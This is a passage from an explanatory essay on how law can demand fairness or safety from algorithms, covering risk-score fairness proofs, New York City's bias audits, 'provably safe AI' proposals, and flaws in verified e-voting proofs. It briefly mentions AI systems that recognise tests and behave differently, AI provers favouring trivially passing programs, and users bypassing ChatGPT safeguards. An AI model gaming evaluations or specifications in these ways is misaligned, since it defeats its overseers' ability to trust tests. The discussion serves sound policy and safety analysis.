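The same arithmetic limits what a law can require of risk scores, which courts, lenders and employers use to predict people's behaviour. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants not charged with a new crime within two years, the score had rated about 45% of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23% of white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the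 same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were largely correct. Within months, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that such conflicts are unavoidable.

An invented example shows why. A score flags some people in two groups of 1,000 as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who later reoffend | 500 | 200 |
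| People whom the score flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged people who do not | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders whom the score misses | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

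Suppose the designers make both error rates the same across the groups, so that in each group the score catches 60% of reoffenders and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In group A it now flags 300 reoffenders and 50 others, so 86% of its flags are right. In group B it flags 120 reoffenders and 80 others, so 60% are right. A judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on group B.

No adjustment removes the conflict. Write *p* for a group's base rate, the proportion who reoffend. By Bayes' rule,

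$$\text{odds that a flag is right} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{share of reoffenders flagged}}{\text{share of non-reoffenders flagged}}.$$

If the error rates are equal, the last fraction is the same for both groups, so the odds that a flag is correct must differ when the base rates differ. The only exception is a score that never wrongly flags anyone, which makes the odds infinite in both groups. Equal base rates and such scores are both uncommon when people predict human behaviour.

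The proofs take the recorded outcomes as given. Courts observe only arrests and charges, not crimes, so if the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have a higher recorded base rate for the same behaviour. Part of the difference in base rates between groups may come from this kind of recording error. Correcting the records could shrink the conflict, but it would disappear only if the corrected rates were equal.

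If a statute forbids "bias" without naming a measure, almost every score of this kind violates at least one reasonable reading of it. Consistently with the proofs, a legislature can still choose any of the measures, limit the gap in each, or require a more accurate score, which can reduce all the gaps together. The proofs do not show that fairness is mathematically impossible or that regulators should leave scores alone, as some people conclude.

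The choice of which error to limit should depend on what happens to the people flagged. If a flag sends someone to jail before trial, wrongly flagging harmless people is the worst error, and a law could cap how much the rate of that error differs between groups. If a flag brings an offer of drug treatment, missing people who need it may matter more. A sound law would name the error, set the cap and acknowledge that the other measures will differ between groups.

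### New York City's one ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law, commonly called the "AI Bias Law", as the first of its kind in the United States. Since July 2023 the city has enforced the law's main requirement, that an independent auditor carry out a "bias audit" of the software within the year before an employer uses it. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

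The city's rules base the audit on one number, the impact ratio. For software that accepts or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no passing mark. Local Law 144 allows an employer with a ratio of 0.5 to publish it and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

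The ratio measures how often the software selects people, not whether it selects the right ones. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 200 in each group are qualified. The software selects 100 men, all of them qualified, and 100 women at random. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but a qualified man has a 50% chance of selection and a qualified woman has only 10%.

The ratio can also be low when the software makes no mistakes. If a job requires an electrician's licence, which 300 of the men and 150 of the women have, software that selects exactly the licensed applicants has a ratio of 0.5. Whether that is discrimination depends on whether the job really needs the licence, which an auditor can't tell from selection rates.

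For software that gives scores, the rules compare the proportion of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 men and 500 of the 1,000 women score above it, but men have the 100 highest scores. The ratio is again 1, even though an employer who interviews only the top 100 will interview no women.

The term "bias audit" makes a high ratio easy to misread. An employer can truthfully announce that an independent auditor examined its software for bias and found ratios near 1, and most applicants would take this to mean that the software is unbiased. They would be mistaking one property for another, as people do when they call differentially private data anonymous, though here no theorem supports the claim.

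Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law covers them, because it applies only when software substantially assists or replaces a human decision. In a 2024 study, researchers checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had posted an audit. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it did not apply. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, so the published ratios are probably better than is typical of the software in use.

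The city chose selection rates because employers know whom they selected but rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, which makes error rates hard to measure. A sound law could still have called the document a selection-rate report and required the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses. It could also have required employers to test the software periodically on a sample of applicants whom human assessors had judged without seeing the scores. Auditors could then have reported, for each group, how often the software rejected people the assessors considered qualified. This test would have missed the assessors' own biases, but it would have caught the software that chose women at random.

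## Can an AI system be "provably safe", and what have lawmakers been told?

Some researchers want much stronger evidence about powerful AI systems than a bias audit provides. They propose that developers prove mathematically that a system will not cause certain harms, and that governments eventually ban dangerous systems that lack such a proof.

*Provably safe systems* (2023) contains the boldest version of this proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over an AI that surpasses people, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short and simple program can check one. People could therefore let an AI they distrust write software, as long as it also supplied a proof that the software met their requirements. Software with such a proof attached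 is called proof-carrying code. Under this plan, powerful chips would run only proof-carrying code, and drones and DNA-synthesis machines would require proofs before acting.

### A proof about an insulin pump

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the system will meet the specification or its probability of failing will stay within a stated limit.

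An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose software controls an insulin pump for someone with diabetes.

- The world model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar by at most 3 points.
- The specification requires that the pump never push blood sugar below 4, the level at which it becomes dangerously low.
- Before each dose, the software subtracts 4 from the current reading, divides by 3, and never gives more than the result.

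The proof takes one line. If the reading is *g*, the dose is at most (*g* − 4)/3 units, so blood sugar falls by at most *g* − 4 and cannot end below 4. At a reading of 10, for example, the pump gives at most 2 units.

Suppose the patient goes running, and exercise makes each unit lower blood sugar by 4 points. Two units take the patient from 10 to 2, low enough to cause a collapse. The proof is still valid, but the world model it relies on is wrong. The specification also has a gap, because a pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy it while the patient died of high blood sugar.

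Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate both problems. Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of overestimating it where that is feasible. They want the public to decide what risk is acceptable, ideally by deliberating together. They also show how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about *n* steps supports a confidence of only

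$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes takes 10,000 steps in about five weeks.

A chatbot has no short specification like the pump's. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice, and whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. The pump's rule is at level 3, for hand-written specifications of limited properties.

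### What Congress heard

In written testimony for a Senate hearing on July 25, 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicted that people would eventually develop AI that is "provably safe and beneficial, which can then be mandated" (Russell, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio was also a witness (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023), and both later co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

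The rest of Russell's testimony showed that a mandate was not close, though a senator who remembered only that phrase might have thought it was. Russell wrote that nobody knew how to write a useful criterion that would ban just the systems that threaten human survival, and that nobody understood AI well enough to require designs with reasonably guaranteed safety, as governments do for nuclear reactors. He proposed simpler rules for the meantime, such as taking a system off the market if it copies itself or breaks into other computers, and warned that a system could follow these rules and still be dangerous.

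He was less careful about what a proof covers. One of the research programmes he listed would confine AI systems to provably sound reasoning, so that they "cannot deceive or give incorrect answers". Sound reasoning leads from true premises to true conclusions, but a system that starts from an outdated drug dosage can reason flawlessly and still give a fatal answer. Russell, testifying as the expert, left out the assumption that the premises are true. That December he gave a Senate forum on AI risk a second statement, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), which drew partly on the first.

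Tegmark and Omohundro also blur the distinction between statistical evidence and mathematical proof when they compare their plan to drug regulation, under which a company must "prove" to experts that a medicine meets safety standards. Companies do this with clinical trials, which test medicines on samples of people, and regulators sometimes withdraw medicines that passed. A reader who knows only this statistical sense of "prove" would misunderstand how much a mathematical proof promises and how hard it is to get.

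Legislators have since asked for certainty without saying what would count as certainty. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports a House hearing at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that AI should not be released "until we know it's safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, to be "aligned with human values". As a formal specification, that requirement is close to level 7, and nobody knows how to write a specification at that level.

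Most of the requests that reached Congress in 2026 were about tests and audits. In September OpenAI asked for testing protocols, independent assessment and pre-release evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked senators for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Tegmark was due to speak at a private Senate briefing on the day of the letter (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

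In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, warned senators that once AI systems do the research at AI companies, people will depend on AI-generated explanations to understand what is happening. Machine-checked proofs might help with this problem because they don't require anyone to trust the AI that wrote them, but people would still have to understand what the AI had proved.

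### How far a certified image classifier can be trusted

Researchers have already proved very narrow safety properties of neural networks. An image classifier can mistake a stop sign for something else after changes too small for a person to notice. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a tight guarantee against such changes for a method called randomised smoothing.

1. The system makes many copies of a picture, say 100,000, and adds random noise to each. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue channel, with a brightness from 0 to 1. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ, here 0.5.
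2. The classifier labels every copy, and the system answers with the commonest label.
3. From the count, the system calculates a lower bound *p* on the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If about 90,300 of the copies do, *p* is 0.9 with 99.9% confidence.

The theorem then gives a radius *R*. No change to the original picture smaller than *R* can alter the system's answer, where

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64.$$

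Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each channel.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 channels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes all of them equally, the total size of the change is the change per channel times the square root of 150,528, or about 388. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a change of only 0.64/388, or 0.00165, per channel. Image files usually store brightness in 255 steps, so this is about 0.4 of a step. Raising every channel by one step, which nobody would see, takes the picture outside the guarantee.

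The radius allows much bigger changes in fewer places. An attacker who alters only one channel of one pixel could move it 163 steps without changing the answer. But a sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each channel by 0.3 has a size of 10.4, which is 16 times the radius. More testing would not help much, because even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the radius would be only about 1.9.

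The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so if the system misreads a stop sign as a speed limit, the theorem certifies that mistake too. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. A company could truthfully call its road-sign reader "certifiably robust", and a transport minister could easily take that to cover snow, graffiti and a sign seen from an angle. The theorem covers these only if they change the picture by less than the radius.

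### Verified software

Engineers have proved much broader properties of ordinary software. For example, there is a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, an operating system kernel, meets its specification. A kernel is the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and devices. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, professional hackers who already controlled one part of a drone helicopter's computer could not break through seL4 to the rest.

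In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, describes such a result as proof that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification". The value of the proof therefore depends on the specification. Suppose an engineer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The engineer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

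Omissions from real proofs are harder to spot. WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, uses a handshake in which a device and a router agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved this handshake secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick devices into installing a key they had already used, and then decrypt some of their traffic. The attack did not contradict the proofs, which showed that the key stayed secret but did not model when a device should install it.

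A proof can also depend on neighbouring code that nobody has verified. In November 2025 the company Cryspen corrected libcrux, its library of formally verified cryptography, which gave wrong results on some ARM processors. The error was in a small function that replaced a processor instruction on chips that lack it. The proofs assumed this function was correct.

Verification is still useful despite these failures, because a proof leaves less to test and shows testers where to look. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues searched three verified distributed systems, which run across several computers, and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols themselves. The bugs came from assumptions about a small amount of surrounding code, mostly where verified and unverified parts met. Fonseca's team built a tool that could detect 13 of them automatically.

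Tegmark and Omohundro underestimate this remaining work when they write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That specification would allow in a thief with a stolen password. A program can also be proved to meet the specification while an attacker gets in through the hardware, for example by reading memory so rapidly that neighbouring bits flip. The proof would need an accurate model of the chip to rule that out.

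### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, verification took so much labor that only a few critical programs were verified. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years proving that roughly 8,700 lines of code were correct. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon make such proofs routine, and this part of their forecast has held up well. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of mathematical results that specialists had been unable to prove for decades.

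Tegmark calls the new way of programming "vericoding". In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a person writing the specification while an AI writes both the code and the proof, and a small checker then examines the proof. The checker makes it safe to accept a proof from an unreliable author. But as proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the specification and the world model. If an AI writes those as well, the checker will not detect a specification that is too weak. An AI trained on successful proofs may also learn to favour the easiest program that meets the specification, such as one that returns an empty list.

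Britain has put more public money into these ideas than any other government whose plans lawmakers commonly cite. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. According to its original thesis, published in early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's actions against a model and a specification.

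The programme has since dropped part of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the same abilities. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, set out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for proving and modelling. Ammann also acknowledges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects and is due to end in late 2027.

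The programme has therefore shifted to proving things about the software and control systems that AI produces. These proofs establish little about what the AI itself might do. A minister who heard in 2024 that Britain was funding "guaranteed safe AI" would need to know about this change. Ammann acknowledges that difficulties remain. As AI systems do more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit. Anyone who receives a proof from someone else also needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

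### What a thousand clean tests show

Companies currently rely mainly on tests, and tests can also support a numerical claim. Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

If a system completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit when there are no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials.

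| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even specialists overstate such results. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a driverless car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below that level, a car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure.

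The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. Suppose one real request in 100 is of a kind the testers never tried, and the system fails on half of those. Its true failure rate is at least 0.5%, which is above the limit the tests seemed to establish. Attackers look for such requests. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and that users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The assumption also fails if a system can recognise a test and behaves differently during it.

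A proof would also cover untested requests, as long as its specification and world model covered them. Choosing between a proof and a set of tests means choosing which assumption is easier to check.

### Is the plan feasible?

Critics doubt that anyone will produce such proofs for the systems people worry about most. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that any provably safe design would need far too much computing power to build, and who points out that a proof based on today's physics might fail when physicists revise their theories. It also cites the view that theoretical guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable environments.

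Physics is the least serious of these worries. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate for anything a present-day AI could do, and that a specification can forbid a system from leaving the conditions where those theories hold. They concede that physics alone would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on details of human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

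Supporters of provably safe AI have two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to critics who prefer testing, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a good enough model. The second is that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work, in which case the world must be predictable enough to model. That doesn't quite follow, because an AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a proof must cover every plan the system might follow. A model good enough for planning may also be a neural network that no person can inspect.

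Recent research on learned world models supports both sides. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents can learn models that can be formally analysed, and cites work that measures how far a simplified model departs from the original. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and warns that accurate prediction alone does not make a model safe, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can still lead to dangerous decisions.

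In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no procedure can decide for every possible AI whether it will do harm. Their argument rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve: determining for every other program whether it will ever stop. Their conclusion is true, but it does not make the plan impossible, as some critics claim, because the plan does not need such a procedure. Russell suggested that computers should run only programs known to be safe, so such a computer would reject any program that came without a proof. It would also reject many safe programs, and a legislature could reasonably decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable.

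Provable safety might mean giving up a great deal of capability, because today's leading AI systems are large neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro think such networks are too messy to verify easily, and expect that provably safe systems will mostly be ordinary programs that AI has extracted from them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes guaranteed safety by design among its research goals, illustrates the limits with a physicist who can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one by which she recognises her mother. Systems limited to what someone can write down and verify may be much less useful, and companies would be under pressure to use unverified ones.

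Dalrymple and colleagues compare their plan to bridge-building. About a quarter of American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4%. This supports their view that theory adds something testing can't. But engineers made bridges safer with approximate models, generous safety margins and regular inspections, without ever proving that a bridge would stand. The partial version of the plan, in which developers prove what they can about critical components and test the rest, looks much more achievable than a proof about a whole AI system.

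### What laws ask for instead

No American or European law on advanced AI requires a mathematical proof of safety. Current rules have companies describe how they manage risk, and some add an outside check.

| Law or commitment | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models | Published safety frameworks and disclosures | Mainly the developer, with penalties for violations |
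| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assessing and reducing serious risks, and documenting it | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (2026) | A published framework and a yearly audit | An independent auditor, from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 (2026) | Rules for designated bodies that assess AI systems | The designated bodies |
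| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors whom the companies hire |

Illinois goes furthest. Its audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), describes the change as a move from documenting risk management to showing that it works as intended.

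Confirming that a framework works "as intended" does not show that the model is safe. Suppose a developer's framework says that it will try 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, and release the model if it refuses them all. The model does, and an auditor correctly confirms that the developer followed its framework. But the tests rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. If users make 100,000 such requests, the model could help with up to 300 of them, or more if the users are cleverer than the testers.

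An early version of SB 813 is the clearest example of a draft that came close to treating an audit as a guarantee. The California Legislature's 2025 text would have let private organisations certify that a developer exercised "heightened care", giving the developer a defence against some injury lawsuits. The certificate would have counted against an injured person in court, although it showed only that the developer had met the certifying organisation's standards. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 is narrower. According to CIO Dive, it sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that they may also assess systems against an advanced safety standard.

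A clause in the Illinois act looks similar but is harmless. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer may choose to follow a designated federal standard, and the state then deems the developer compliant to the extent that it meets that standard. The clause determines which rules apply and does not certify that the model is safe.

Other drafts are clearer about what an assessment measures. The Ohio Legislature's *H. B. No. 628* would require organisations that want to verify AI systems to propose a definition of acceptable risk reduction, with measurements, baselines and targets. It accurately calls those measurements "reasonable proxies". The bill's weakness is that the organisation seeking the work would propose its own passing mark. At the federal level, the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also provides for independent verification organisations, and the law firm DLA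 Piper (2026) describes a second proposal under which the government would license them.

Some drafters prefer "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to convey that distinction to the public. An early version required developers to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had dangerous abilities. A later one asked for reasonable assurance and explained that this did not mean certainty, and the last asked only for reasonable care. Opponents still objected that the bill demanded the impossible, because nobody could rule out every misuse. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought it might lead people to believe the technology was under control.

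The White House accord, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, raises the opposite worry, that its audits will mean too little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the commitments are voluntary. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the timetable supports her concern. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, while minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may have no common standard to apply for the first month.

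Senators have also considered using the word "proof." Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Here "proof" means evidence about a company's conduct, such as test records and staffing, which it could provide without a mathematical proof. The drafters could avoid confusion by writing "evidence," since some election laws already use "proof" in its mathematical sense.

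## What happened when election laws required mathematical proof?

Since 2014 a Swiss regulation has let cantons offer internet voting to all their voters only if mathematical proofs can show whether anyone altered the votes. Several American states require audits with a proved limit on the chance of certifying the wrong winner. Both kinds of rule legally require a formal property, which no law on advanced AI does.

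### Checking a vote that nobody can see

Observers can watch the ballot box in a paper election, but online votes are encrypted and counted by computers, so voters and auditors need another way to detect tampering. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes how the system that Swiss Post planned to introduce in 2019, with software from the Spanish company Scytl, was supposed to work.

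1. Before the vote, a print office posts each voter a sheet with a different secret code for every possible answer.
2. The voter chooses an answer on a phone or computer, which encrypts it and sends it in.
3. The servers work out the code for the encrypted answer without decrypting it, and send the code back. The voter compares it with the sheet. If a virus had changed "yes" to "no", the wrong code would come back.
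4. After voting closes, several servers in turn shuffle all the votes and encrypt them afresh, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter.
5. Each server produces a proof that the votes it passed on are the votes it received, without revealing the order. Auditors check these proofs with software.
6. The servers decrypt the shuffled votes and prove that they did so correctly.

The codes provide "individual verifiability", because each voter can check their own vote. The proofs about shuffling and decryption provide "universal verifiability", because auditors can check the whole count. The Swiss regulation allowed a system with individual verifiability to serve up to half the voters, and required both properties before it could serve everyone. It assumed that at least one server-side component was honest, and required the checks to work even if all the others tried to cheat.

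### The forged proof

In 2017 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, decided to require providers of universally verifiable voting systems to publish their source code. Swiss Post did so on February 7, 2019. Less than five weeks later, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that a dishonest server could change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni had each found the same flaw independently.

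The flaw was in a step called a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A server fixes some numbers that describe how it shuffled the votes, without revealing them, and then has to answer random questions consistently with them. The proof is convincing only if the server can't change the numbers after it receives the questions.

A commitment uses two public numbers, *H* and *G*. To commit to a secret number *a*, the server picks a random number *r* and publishes *H*<sup>*r*</sup> × *G*<sup>*a*</sup>. Suppose *H* is 2 and *G* is 8. A server that commits to 1, with *r* equal to 4, publishes 2<sup>4</sup> × 8<sup>1</sup>, which is 128. But 8 is 2<sup>3</sup>, and a server that knows this can later claim that it had committed to 2, with *r* equal to 1, because 2<sup>1</sup> × 8<sup>2</sup> is also 128. In general, if *G* is *H*<sup>*e*</sup>, then

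$$H^{r}G^{a} = H^{r'}G^{b} \quad\text{where}\quad r' = r + e(a-b).$$

The number *e*, here 3, is called a trapdoor. In the real system the numbers have about 600 digits and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a huge prime, so nobody can feasibly work out *e* from *H* and *G*. Scytl's code, however, chose secret exponents at random and calculated the public numbers from them. Every server that ran the code therefore had the trapdoor, at least briefly, and the proof relied on the software erasing it.

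Lewis and colleagues published forged proofs so that others could check them. Their small example has two votes for one candidate and one each for a second and a third. The first server to shuffle changes one of the leader's votes into a vote for the second candidate, who then wins by two votes to one. To do this, the server must know the random numbers that the voters' devices used for encryption, which it could get by infecting the devices. In another attack, the last server needs nothing from voters' devices, but it can add votes only for certain candidates and only under certain ballot rules. Without those conditions, it could still spoil selected votes.

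The simple fix is for the software to derive the public numbers using a published procedure that leaves nobody with a trapdoor, and for the auditors to check that it did.

### Why the formal proof missed it

Scytl had a formal proof that its system was secure, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error. The proof assumed the shuffle was sound, based on an informal reading of a theorem by the cryptographers Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth. That theorem holds only if nobody knows the trapdoor, but Scytl's proof did not model how the software chose the public numbers. Similarly, the proofs about Wi-Fi did not model when a device installs its key.

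Scytl later said that its code already contained a safe routine for choosing the numbers. But the software never used the routine for this purpose, and as far as Haines and colleagues know, none of the official auditors noticed.

Later in March the researchers reported a flaw in individual verifiability too. The voter's device has to prove that the vote and the codes match by answering a challenge that it calculates from its own earlier steps. The theorem behind this method assumes that the prover receives the statement before proving it. Scytl's software left part of the statement out of the calculation, so a dishonest device could calculate the challenge and choose that part afterwards. A voter could receive all the right codes while the device sent a meaningless vote, which the servers would later discard as invalid.

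### What Swiss officials said

Swiss Post stressed in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that the flaw did not let anyone break into the system. An attacker would have needed control of the company's secure computers and help from several insiders. Swiss Post also admitted that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it.

Swiss Post's point about insiders was true but a poor defence, because universal verifiability is meant to catch dishonest insiders. The regulation required it to work even if only one component was honest. In the same statement, Swiss Post compared universal verifiability to recounting paper ballots, but the flaw would have let an insider rig the recount too.

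The Swiss Federal Chancellery was more exact in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), explaining that the system "does not generate conclusive mathematical proofs" about manipulation and therefore does not meet the legal requirements. The Chancellery did not need to estimate how likely an attack was, because the law required the proofs themselves.

Swiss Post was running a public hacking contest at the time. About 3,200 people took part and sent in 173 findings, of which officials confirmed 16, all at the lowest level of severity. No participant managed to alter a vote in the electronic ballot box. Lewis and colleagues had not joined because they would not accept the conditions, which included a 45-day wait before publishing a vulnerability. They worked from a copy of the code circulating online. The contest tested whether outsiders could break in, so it did not address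 the missing guarantee, which concerned insiders.

After the second flaw, Swiss Post withdrew its system from the national vote of May 19, including the older version that four cantons had been using, which shared one of the weaknesses. The Chancellery had no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes (Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019)). By the middle of the year, Swiss Post and the canton of Geneva, which ran the only other system, had both withdrawn their systems, and Switzerland had no internet voting.

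### The same flaw in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales used Scytl's software for iVote, its internet and telephone voting system. Early voting for the state election of March 23, 2019 had already begun when news of the flaw arrived from Switzerland. The state's Electoral Commission confirmed that iVote had the same flaw and announced a patch. The commission remained confident in the system because the shuffling ran on a machine that was not connected to any other, so "a person would need to gain access to the physical machine" (SBS's *Serious flaw hits NSW voting system*).

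That November Vanessa Teague, one of the researchers who had found the original flaw, showed that a slightly modified attack could also forge iVote's proof of correct decryption. Someone who controlled the process could have turned valid votes into invalid ones and produced a false proof that nothing was wrong. More than 234,000 people had voted through iVote. The Commission replied that an expert would have had to get access to the decryption machine, and that it was confident this had not happened. The Commission was only then installing a better version of the proof, according to iTnews' *NSW iVote system may have been vulnerable to voter fraud at election* (2019).

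The Commission was probably right that nobody had tampered with the votes. But its evidence was that doors were locked and duties were divided, and verifiability is supposed to make that kind of assurance unnecessary. Teague also pointed out that the Commission ran both the shuffling and the decryption on Scytl's software, so an attacker who had compromised one could plausibly have compromised the other.

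The state released the iVote code in July 2019, after the election. It later agreed to publish code six months before future elections, but rejected a panel of technology experts that could publicly recommend against using the system. The government argued that the panel would "undermine the independence of the Electoral Commissioner" (iTnews' *NSW govt agrees to open iVote code to public*).

iVote ended after a technical failure, not because of the proofs. In December 2021 the failure stopped some people from voting in local elections, and a court ordered new votes in some areas. According to iTnews' *NSW internet voting revival needs even more legal changes*, the Commission conceded in its final review of internet voting that the processes for verifying votes "are not generally understood by electors or political participants". A replacement system for blind voters, due by the 2027 election,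 is delayed because the government refused to fund it.

### The Swiss rules of 2022

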